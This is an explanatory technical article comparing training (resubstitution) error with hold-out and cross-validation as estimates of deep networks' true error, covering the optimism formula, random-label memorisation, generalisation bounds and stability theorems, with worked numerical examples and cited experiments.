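# Cross-validation and training error (resubstitution) as estimates of how well deep neural networks generalise

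## What do training error and cross-validation each estimate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A deep network passes its input through many layers of them. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Most users care about how the network performs on examples not used in training, such as the scans of next month's patients. Nobody can measure that performance in advance, so developers estimate it from the data they already have.

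One way to estimate how well a network generalises is to test the trained network on its own training examples, which gives the training error, also called the resubstitution error. Cross-validation takes more work because the developer retrains the network several times, holding back some of the examples each time, and tests each copy on the examples left out of its training. Both methods come from statistics and are decades older than deep learning.

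### True error

A training set consists of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input such as an image and y is its correct label. The usual theory assumes that these examples and future ones are independent draws from the same fixed but unknown distribution D. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is the classification error, the fraction of wrong answers. Practitioners seldom train networks on this loss directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it. They use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The definitions that follow work for either loss, but the figures are all classification errors.

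The true error of a trained network f is its expected loss on a new example:

$$\mathrm{Err}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

For classification, this is the probability that the network misclassifies the next example. It is also called generalisation error or risk. Computing it requires knowing D, which is possible only in a simulation.

### Training error

The crudest way round the problem is to let the training data stand in for D. Ghane and Braga-Neto (2021), in *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation*, describe training error in just this way: give each training example a weight of 1/n, give everything else a weight of zero, and put that artificial distribution into the formula for the true error. The result is

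$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Training error is the number of mistakes the finished network makes on its training examples, divided by the number of examples. The name "resubstitution" fits because the training examples go back into the classifier as test cases. Ghane and Braga-Neto credit the estimator to a 1947 paper by C. Smith on discrimination, an older statistical term for classification. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, called it the apparent error rate and observed that it is usually lower than the true error, because the same data are used to construct and evaluate the rule.

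Training error is sometimes confused with the running loss that software typically prints while a network trains. The running loss is an average over small batches of examples, and it mixes results from many different settings of the weights. It also often includes the effects of dropout (switching off random parts of the network at each step) and augmentation (randomly flipping, shifting or cropping the images). Computing the training error takes one more pass over the training set after the last update to the weights, with dropout and augmentation switched off.

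### Hold-out and cross-validation

The obvious remedy for testing on the training data is to keep some data back. A hold-out estimate is the average loss on m examples that took no part in training:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{hold}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(f(x'_j), y'_j)$$

The formula is the same as before, except that the network was not trained on the examples x′. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, described a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". Stone's examples of this idea go back to 1931, when Larson split educational data at random to see how much a regression's accuracy fell on the second part. In 1941, Horst found a similar drop in predictions of success in marriage.

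Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training, and a small held-out set gives a noisy estimate of the network's true error. If the true error is 12%, the measured error on 200 held-out examples has a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 2.3 percentage points.

Cross-validation lets every example serve for both training and testing, though never for the same network. In k-fold cross-validation the developer shuffles the data and cuts it into k equal parts, called folds. The developer then trains a network from scratch on all the folds but the first and tests it on the first, trains another on all but the second and tests it on the second, and so on. With I₁, …, I_k as the folds and f₋ᵢ as the network trained without fold i, the estimate is

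$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\frac{k}{n}\sum_{j\in I_i} \ell(f_{-i}(x_j), y_j)$$

The inner sum gives the average loss on one left-out fold, which holds n/k examples, and the outer sum averages over the folds. Because the folds are equal in size, the result equals the total loss on all the examples divided by n.

Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with as many folds as examples. Each network trains on n − 1 examples and is tested on the remaining one. Stone credits the method's development to Lachenbruch, who took up a suggestion that Mosteller and Wallace made in 1963, and credits the first clear general statement of it to Mosteller and Tukey in 1968. They wrote that repeating the exercise for every case "squeezes the data almost dry", and warned in the same passage that the extra computation might be hard to face. Stone extended the method to choosing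 a predictor as well as assessing one.

### One network, or the procedure that made it

Cross-validation tests different networks from the one that people eventually use. With 1,000 images and five folds, it tests five models, each trained on 800 images. The final model is trained on all 1,000, so it is not obvious what the cross-validation result estimates.

There are two candidates. The first is the true error of the final model, this particular network with these particular weights. The second is the average true error of the training procedure. To find it, one would draw a fresh dataset of the same size, train with a fresh random seed, record the true error of the result, and repeat this endlessly. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If A(S, r) is the network that the procedure produces from dataset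 S and seed r, the second target is

$$\overline{\mathrm{Err}}_n = \mathbb{E}_{S,\,r}\big[\mathrm{Err}(A(S, r))\big], \qquad |S| = n$$

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) explain in *Cross-validation* that someone about to deploy a model wants to know the error of that model. A researcher comparing two training methods has more use for each method's average error across training sets, since a method can do better on one dataset by luck.

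Cross-validation estimates the average error of the models a training procedure produces. The examples in a left-out fold are independent of the network trained without them, so the expected error on that fold equals the procedure's average true error when it trains on n − n/k examples. The same is true of the mean over all folds. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) draws the same conclusion and adds that the result need not be the error of the current model. In the example with 1,000 images, five-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the procedure's average error when it trains on 800. Treating this as an estimate of the final model's error also requires assuming that the other 200 images make little difference and that the final model is typical of those the procedure produces. For linear regression, Bates and colleagues proved that the cross-validation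 estimate is closer to the average error than to the error of the model at hand.

For deep networks, the difference between the two targets depends partly on the random seed, because two runs on identical data with different seeds end with different weights. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one network with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and found that accuracies of 90.5% and 91.0% were about equally common. A difference of half a point could therefore come from the seed alone.

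But those accuracies were measured on a finite set of test images, and most of their spread may have little to do with true error. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) ran the same CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times with different seeds. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Jordan calculated how much of this spread would appear if each network made its mistakes on different test images independently, and attributed only the excess to real differences between networks. The resulting standard deviation of the true error was about 0.03 points. A simpler check gave a consistent result. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

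So for a standard, fully trained image classifier, the choice of seed barely changes the true error, and a similar experiment on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, gave nearly the same figure. But when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, on a paraphrase task, the true error varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 0.2 points for the smaller BERT-base. Jordan kept the training data fixed throughout, so these figures exclude any variation that a new training set would add.

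### How to judge an estimate

Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,000 labelled images and the final model gets 20 of them wrong, a training error of 2%. In five-fold cross-validation, the five fold models together misclassify 130 left-out images, an error of 13%. Suppose also that the final model's true error, which would be unknown in practice, is 12%. Training error then underestimates the true error by 10 percentage points, and cross-validation overestimates it by 1.

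Bias is an average over datasets, so the differences of −10 points for training error and +1 for cross-validation on this one dataset are not themselves biases. Another 1,000 images would have given a different final model, true error and counts of mistakes. The +1 in particular may mean very little. If the 1,000 cross-validation results were independent, chance alone would move the number of mistakes by about 11 either way, or roughly one percentage point, so a procedure with no bias could easily produce 130 mistakes where 120 would have been exactly right.

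To judge an estimator, then, one has to imagine the whole experiment repeated on many datasets and look at the distribution of the estimate minus the true error. Ghane and Braga-Neto call this the deviation distribution. Its mean is the bias:

$$\mathrm{Bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - \mathrm{Err}\big]$$

An estimator with a negative bias is optimistic because, on average, it makes the network look better than it is. One with a positive bias is pessimistic. Efron uses "optimism" to mean the expected true error minus the expected training error.

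The second thing to look at is the variance of the deviation, which measures how widely the errors of estimation scatter around their mean. It differs from the variance of the estimate alone because the true error also changes from one dataset to the next:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - \mathrm{Err}) = \mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Err}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}, \mathrm{Err})$$

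An estimator gains from the last term if it tends to be high on the datasets where the true error is high. The root mean square (RMS) combines bias and variance into a typical size of miss:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - \mathrm{Err})^2\big]} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - \mathrm{Err})}$$

A simulation by Efron shows why the bias of training error has to be judged over many datasets. He drew 100 datasets of 14 cases each from a known distribution and fitted a simple linear classifier to each one. Training error was optimistic, falling below the true error by 9.6 percentage points on average, but the gap had a standard deviation of 11.3 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, training error would have exceeded the true error in about one dataset in five, and anyone who saw only one of those datasets would have wrongly concluded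 that training error is pessimistic.

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimated the average gap at 9.1 points, which is nearly right. It removed almost all of the bias, but its estimates varied so much that it was hardly more accurate than training error on a given dataset. Its RMS error was about 14.4 points, against 14.9 for training error. These figures come from only fourteen cases and should not be applied to deep networks. Toussaint described the same problem in verse in *In Search of the Infamous Error Rate*, writing that resubstitution tends to underestimate error and that leave-one-out is unbiased but varies too much.

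Measuring bias for a deep network takes the same kind of repetition. Ghane and Braga-Neto measured it using LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They drew 200 separate training sets at each of four sizes, from 200 to 800 images, and trained a network on each. They used the tens of thousands of remaining images to closely approximate each network's true error. On average, training error was lower than true error, and this bias shrank as the training sets grew.

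### What deep networks change

Statisticians devised these estimators for models with few parameters and quick, repeatable fitting. A deep network often has enough capacity to fit any labels, even wrong ones, so its training error can be zero whatever its true error. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, call the training error of such overparametrised models "typically uninformative".

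Early stopping makes the distinction between training and test data less clear. Many developers track the loss on a small validation set during training and stop when it no longer improves. Ghane and Braga-Neto used 10% of each training set for this and stopped after ten passes through the data without improvement. The validation examples are not used to update the weights directly, but they affect which weights the finished network has. Under the same rule, five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 images would use 720 images to fit each fold model's weights, 80 to decide when to stop and 200 to test it. Using the 200 test images to choose the stopping point would leave the other 800 for fitting the weights, but the test images would then have influenced training.

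Cross-validation also takes more computation. Training error needs no extra training runs, while five-fold cross-validation needs five on top of the one that produces the final model, and leave-one-out on 1,000 images needs 1,000. Ghane and Braga-Neto consider such retraining no longer viable for deep learning in general, and describe a single separate test set as the norm. That works well where labelled data are cheap and plentiful, but a small test set gives a noisy estimate, which is the problem cross-validation was supposed to reduce.

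## Why can a deep network's training error say so little about its true error?

Training error tends to be too low because each label influences the prediction that is later compared with it. For squared loss, Efron found an exact formula for the average underestimate in the simplest case, where the new data have the same inputs but new labels.

### The covariance formula

Suppose that each label is yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where g is the real relationship and εᵢ is independent noise with mean zero and variance s². A model trained on these labels makes the prediction ŷᵢ at input xᵢ. Now imagine measuring the same input again and getting a fresh label yᵢ*, with new noise. The expected squared errors on the fresh and the old label are

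$$\mathbb{E}[(y_i^* - \hat{y}_i)^2] = \mathbb{E}[y_i^{*2}] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i^*]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_i^2]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2] = \mathbb{E}[y_i^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i\hat{y}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_i^2]$$

The middle term splits into a product in the first line because the fresh label is independent of the prediction. The old label is not. Both labels have the same distribution, so subtracting the second line from the first leaves twice the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ. Averaging over the examples gives the optimism:

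$$\text{Optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) calls the covariances "self-influence terms". The derivation requires no assumptions about the model, so the formula holds for a deep network as well as for a straight line.

In linear regression with p parameters, n examples and noise variance s², the covariances add up to ps², and the optimism is 2ps²/n. With 10 parameters, 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the optimism is 0.2. If the linear model is correct, training error averages 0.9 and the error on fresh labels averages 1.1. A statistician who knows the noise variance can correct for the optimism by adding 0.2 to the training error.

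An interpolating model reproduces every training label exactly, so ŷᵢ = yᵢ, each covariance is s², and the optimism is 2s². Since the training error is zero, the model's error on fresh labels is also 2s². Half of this error comes from noise in the fresh labels, which no model could predict, and half from noise in the training labels, which the model has reproduced.

The correction is right, but it is the same for every interpolating model. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, trace this limitation to the reuse of the training inputs. True error is measured at new inputs, where the optimism depends on how the model behaves between the training points. As the dataset grows, a good interpolating model's error at new inputs can approach the noise level s², even though its error at the training inputs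 stays at 2s². A bad model's error at new inputs can be far higher.

### Networks that fit random labels

Until 2016, it was unclear whether large networks would struggle to fit labels with no pattern in them. If they did, a low training error would at least show that a network had learned something real. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a label picked at random from the ten classes and training standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels.

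The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training time increased only by a small constant factor. They could also fit images made of random noise. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

When labels are assigned at random from ten classes, they are unrelated to the images, so any prediction for a new image has a one in ten chance of matching its label. The network's true error is therefore 90%, even though its training error is 0%.

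Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, but their test error rose towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. But the results with untouched labels matter more in practice. The table gives the CIFAR-10 errors of networks trained without augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Training labels | Training error | Test error |
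|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 0% | 14.3% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | true | 0% | 18.0% |
| Small AlexNet | true | 0% | 23.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | true | 0% | 47.6% |
| Small Inception | random | 0% | 90.2% |

The four networks trained on true labels had the same training error, but their test errors were between 14% and 48%, so training error gave no basis for choosing among them.

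Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this is 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network has about 1.65 million. The proof uses a specially constructed network and shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training also finds such weights in standard networks.

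A later paper, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), showed that networks can learn something about images even when the labels are random. In its experiments, training networks on randomly labelled images affected their further training on different images, helping in some settings and hurting in others.

### How much do networks memorise when the labels are real?

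A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. With real labels, some examples are predictable from the rest of the data and others are not. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, gave each training example a memorisation score:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{-i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here f is a network trained on all the examples, and f₋ᵢ is a network trained without example i. The probabilities are over random seeds. A score near 1 means the network gets the example right only if it has trained on it.

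Averaged over the dataset, the first probability is the expected training accuracy and the second is the expected leave-one-out accuracy. The mean memorisation score therefore equals the expected gap between leave-one-out error and training error. It plays much the same role for classification as the covariances do for squared loss.

Computing the memorisation scores directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. About 32% of the ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Memorisation was much rarer on MNIST,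 where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

Many of the high-scoring images were mislabelled or ambiguous, but others were correctly labelled but unusual. Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with high scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang also looked for CIFAR-100 training images that strongly affected accuracy on particular test images. Retraining without those training images lowered accuracy on those test images from 72% to 45%.

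One explanation is that image collections contain many rare kinds of image, some with a single training example. A network has to memorise that example to do well on others like it. During training it can't distinguish a rare but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both. If this is right, a developer can't make training error trustworthy just by preventing memorisation, because on such data that would raise the true error as well as the training error.

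As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and repeated the experiment by retraining only that layer. The number of images scoring above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so an image left out of the last layer's training was not new to the network. An estimate of true error computed this way would have most of the optimistic bias of training error.

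### Why equal training errors can hide different true errors

Zero training error determines a classifier's answers only on the n training inputs. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label and classifies by looking the label up. This program has zero training error but can only guess the label of an image outside the training set.

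A network's predictions on inputs outside the training set depend on its architecture, initial weights, training algorithm and any augmentation. The effect of the algorithm is clearest in linear regression. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues explain that stochastic gradient descent (repeated small corrections computed from a few examples at a time) finds the set with the smallest norm, or overall size, if the weights start at zero.

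The size of the weights does not reliably supply the information that training error lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a linear method that fits the MNIST training labels exactly. Preprocessing the images cut its test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

Double descent is another case in which true error changes while training error stays the same. Statisticians traditionally expected true error to fall and then rise as a model gains parameters, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that true error can fall a second time once a model has enough parameters to fit the training set perfectly, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The second descent can go lower than the first.

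Patil and colleagues show the pattern in a simulation with 100 examples and between 1 and 300 features. With 100 or more features, least squares can fit all the labels, so training error is zero. True error keeps changing as features are added, and the model with the lowest true error has more features than examples. Training error alone gives no reason to prefer that model to the one with exactly 100 features.

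Researchers disagree about how to interpret the curve. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Curth and colleagues argued that for several methods the second descent disappears if the horizontal axis shows effective parameters, a measure of how flexibly the model responds to its data. That analysis did not cover deep networks, and a better measure on the horizontal axis would not make the training errors of the interpolating models any more informative.

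Training loss can also keep falling after the classification error has reached zero. Cross-entropy depends on how confident the network is, so a network that classifies every training example correctly can lower it further just by becoming more confident. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct label of a training example a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. Doubling the network's raw output scores raises the probability to 0.988 and cuts the loss to 0.012. On a new example where the correct label had a probability of only 0.1, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.30 to 4.41. The predicted class doesn't change for either example, so the classification error doesn't change either. Training loss can therefore fall at this stage while the true classification error stays the same and the true cross-entropy rises.

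### Adding a complexity term

Theorists have tried to make training error usable by adding an allowance for how easily a model could have fitted the data by chance. The resulting bounds have the form

$$\mathrm{Err}(f) \le \widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{train}}(f) + \text{complexity}$$

and hold with high probability, say 95%, over the draw of the training set. For an interpolating network the first term is zero, so the complexity term has to do all the work. Researchers call a bound vacuous if the error it permits is no better than guessing.

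The classic complexity term uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of models can split into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split some sets of three points in every way, but no set of four. *Generalization in Classification* gives the complexity term as a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), where d is the VC dimension and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

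Suppose d is one million and n is 50,000. The square root is then about 4.5, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 million examples. A better constant wouldn't solve the problem. A class flexible enough to produce any labelling of the training inputs and of many further inputs contains a model that fits the training set and is wrong on all those further inputs. A VC bound applies to every model in the class, so it must be large enough to cover that one.

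Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label experiments count against the idea that training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved part of the class. If that part were simple in the VC sense, training on random labels should have produced a high training error. They add that noisy labels limit how tight any bound on the gap between training error and true error can be. If even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples, an interpolating network, whose training error is zero, errs on at least that fraction, so the gap is at least q however much data there is.

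PAC-Bayes bounds charge for the particular network that training produced instead of for the whole class. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution over networks, called the prior. The complexity term depends on how far the result of training departs from it. With a prior that favours short descriptions, the cost of a single network is roughly the number of bits needed to write it down. A simple version is

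$$\mathrm{Err}(f) \le \widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{train}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where C is the length of the description in bits. If the small Inception network takes 32 bits per weight, C is about 53 million, and with 50,000 examples the second term comes to about 19. The bound becomes useful only for networks with a much shorter description.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound on true error for a three-layer network on MNIST, but it applied to a network whose weights vary randomly from one prediction to the next. Later bounds covered a version of the large language model LLaMA 2 that stores each weight in two bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) argues that a bound for a randomised or compressed network need not hold for the original.

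Fine-tuning has made the descriptions much shorter, because if the base model is fixed before the new data arrive, only the change to it needs describing. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. In one configuration of an eight-billion-parameter model, the weights and scaling information for the whole update took 80 bits. Across five models and four benchmarks, they obtained non-vacuous and often tight bounds without holding out any data.

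For an 80-bit update and 5,000 training examples, the simple formula above bounds the true error at 8.2 percentage points above the training error, with 95% confidence. Lamb and colleagues use a formula that can give a smaller margin. Holding out 1,000 of the examples would give a margin of 3.9 points by the standard Hoeffding inequality, whatever the size of the update, but would leave only 4,000 for training. The PAC-Bayes bound also requires that the base model was chosen without using the 5,000 examples, which may be hard to check if they were public when the base model was trained.

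A model restricted to a short description can be less accurate. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied language models trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They made the updates nearly 15,000 times more compressible than ordinary ones, and the resulting models kept 84–97% of the ordinary models' performance. The guaranteed accuracies were within 6–11% of the accuracies the compressed models achieved. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to automatic prompt optimisation, which leaves the weights unchanged, and relies on a more informative prior to keep the bound from being vacuous.

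Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about explanations that appeal to the simplicity of a single model. A model with a short description in one code may have a long one in another, so no model is simple in itself. PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid because the developer must choose the code before seeing the data. How tight they are depends on how well the code happens to suit the problem, and for a large network trained from scratch there is no obvious code to choose.

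### Which algorithms allow a tight bound?

A bound can be valid and still lie far above the true error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied formulas that use only the training set, the trained model and the class it came from. They proved that no such formula can be tight for all training algorithms and all data distributions when the class's VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples. For at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, any such formula fails to come reliably within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error. They argue that the result covers VC bounds and many bounds based on the size of the weights or the curvature of the loss, but acknowledge that others may classify these bounds differently.

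The non-vacuous bounds for language models do not contradict this, since they are tight only when training ends in a model with a short description. A formula that takes the training algorithm into account can also do better. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same model, that model's training error estimates its true error very well. But Gastpar and colleagues found that an algorithm that performs well on certain rich families of problems cannot have a bound that is tight on every distribution.

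*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), a sequel by the same researchers, considers interpolating algorithms with a built-in preference for certain functions. If the number of examples is at most a tenth of the square root of the VC dimension, there are collections of problems on which any estimate computed from the training sample misses the true error by 25 percentage points or more at least one time in six. Cross-validation is computed from the same sample, so it fails on these problems too. The case with more examples than that, but still fewer than the VC dimension, remains partly open.

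The obstacle in these cases is instability. The 2025 paper also proves that a tight bound exists for an algorithm whose true error barely changes when several training examples are removed. The same property helps cross-validation, because the fold models then have nearly the same true error as the final model.

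## When is training error a fair estimate, or even too high?

Training error can also be a fair estimate when the model is stable, meaning that leaving an example out of training would barely change the model's prediction for it. Testing the model on that example is then almost as good as testing it on a new one. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) used this idea in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* to prove that, for a broad class of stable models, the bias of training error shrinks at least as fast as the bias of k-fold cross-validation as the dataset grows.

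### How fast the biases shrink

The theorem compares the model that a procedure produces from n examples with the one it would produce from unlimited data. The typical distance between their predictions shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ), where γ, the convergence rate, is at most 1/2. Part of that distance comes from predictions varying between datasets, and it shrinks in proportion to n^(−γᵥ). The rest is systematic, because a procedure with limited data often smooths over real detail. Whichever part shrinks more slowly determines γ, so γ is never larger than γᵥ.

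With a fixed number of folds k, and with ~ meaning "in proportion to", the biases are

$$\mathrm{Bias}_{\text{train}} \sim -\,n^{-2\gamma_v}, \qquad \mathrm{Bias}_{k\text{-fold}} \sim +\,\frac{1}{k}\,n^{-2\gamma}$$

Training error underestimates the error on new data, while cross-validation overestimates it. Leave-one-out also overestimates it, but its bias shrinks faster than 1/n. The exponents contain a 2 because the expected loss is flat around the best prediction. With squared loss, for example, a prediction 0.1 away from the best one adds only 0.01 to the expected loss.

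Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the average label of the m closest training examples. At a training input, one of those m labels is the input's own, so the covariance between label and prediction is s²/m, where s² is the noise variance. By Efron's formula, training error therefore underestimates the expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs by 2s²/m on average. This optimism is 2s² with one neighbour, when the model fits every training label exactly, but only about 0.002s² with 900 neighbours.

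Averaging over 900 neighbours also blurs real detail, since distant neighbours have systematically different labels. But the blurring affects training examples and new examples almost equally, so training error already includes the error it causes. Cross-validation exaggerates this error because each fold model has fewer examples, so its neighbours lie farther away.

### Why the threshold is one quarter

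Even an unbiased estimate differs from the true error by chance. An average of n losses has a standard error of about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual losses, and the usual 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In large samples, the interval contains the true error 90% of the time only if the bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). A bias proportional to n^(−2γ) shrinks fast enough when γ is above 1/4.

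The same calculation for training error uses γᵥ. If both rates are above 1/4, all three methods give valid intervals. If only γᵥ is above 1/4, training error and leave-one-out give valid intervals, but k-fold cross-validation doesn't. If neither rate is above 1/4, only leave-one-out gives valid intervals.

If n = 10,000, γ = 1/5, γᵥ = 1/3, and σ and the unknown constants are set to one, the bias has a magnitude of about 0.002 for training error and 0.025 for cross-validation, compared with a sampling error of 0.01. A 90% interval would then contain the true error about 89% of the time if centred on the training error, and about 19% of the time if centred on the cross-validation estimate.

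This calculation overstates the bias of cross-validation because it omits the factor 1/k. With five folds, the bias is 0.005, half the sampling error, and the interval contains the true error about 86% of the time. The bias would exceed the sampling error only with more than about ten million examples.

Iyengar and colleagues conclude that k-fold cross-validation never outperforms training error, but they compare only how quickly the two estimates' errors shrink as the sample grows. When those rates are equal, one estimate can still be more accurate because of constant factors. In one of their experiments, cross-validation was much more accurate. They used nearest neighbours to choose a portfolio of five assets, with about 21 neighbours for 2,400 examples. Training error was too low by 1.72 on average, while five-fold cross-validation was off by 0.08. The 90% intervals around the training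 error almost never contained the true value, while 76% of the cross-validation intervals did.

### The random-forest experiment

Random forests gave the opposite result. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. Iyengar and colleagues generated 500 artificial regression datasets with ten features, fitted a forest of 50 trees to each, and estimated each forest's true error on 10,000 new examples. The table gives the share of 90% intervals that contained the true error, and the average bias in thousands of squared-error units. The last row comes from a smaller run of 200 datasets without leave-one-out.

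| Examples | Coverage, training error | Coverage, five-fold | Coverage, leave-one-out | Bias, training error | Bias, five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 77% | 66% | 72% | −0.26 | +0.37 |
| 4,800 | 86% | 47% | 85% | −0.15 | +0.32 |
| 9,600 | 85% | 42% | 90% | −0.11 | +0.28 |
| 19,200 | 86% | 34% | – | −0.07 | +0.23 |

Both biases fell as the datasets grew, but the intervals also narrowed. As a share of the interval's half-width, the bias of five-fold cross-validation rose from about 40% to about 94%, while that of training error stayed near 30%. Using ten or twenty folds helped only a little, with coverage of 42% and 45% respectively at 19,200 examples.

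These forests were unusual, however, because each tree used only about n^0.4 examples, or 39 out of 9,600. Fifty such trees can use at most 1,950 examples in total, so about four-fifths of the "training" examples had no influence on the forest. For those examples, the training error was a hold-out estimate. A forest whose trees are each trained on most of the data would have a far more optimistic training error.

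The nearest-neighbour results do not have this peculiarity, because every example contributes to some predictions. With 9,600 examples and about 900 neighbours, coverage was 88% for training error and 61% for five-fold cross-validation. On a public dataset of a million rows, with 40,000 used for training, coverage was 90% for training error and 81% for cross-validation.

Even when training error is a fair estimate for one model, it can be a bad way to choose between models. Iyengar and colleagues point out that choosing the penalty in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) by minimising training error always gives a penalty of zero.

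### Do deep networks meet the conditions?

The theorem assumes a smooth, bounded loss, so it does not cover classification error, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted class changes. Cross-entropy is smooth, but it is bounded only if the model never gives the correct label a probability close to zero.

The theorem also covers only local averages, such as nearest neighbours and forests, and regular parametric models. A regular parametric model has a fixed number of parameters, a single best setting for them, and a loss that rises in every direction away from that setting. For such models γ and γᵥ are both 1/2, and both biases shrink like 1/n. In a ridge regression with ten features and 4,800 examples, all three methods had coverage of 88% or 89%.

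The theorem relies on an expansion that requires a single well-defined optimum. An interpolating network typically has many weight settings that fit the training labels equally well, so the expansion is not valid for it.

A linear model with enough features has a similar problem. Iyengar and colleagues fitted ridge regression to 1,800 examples with 1,200 features. Over 100 repetitions, coverage was zero for both training error and five-fold cross-validation, and 58% for leave-one-out, even though leave-one-out had very little bias.

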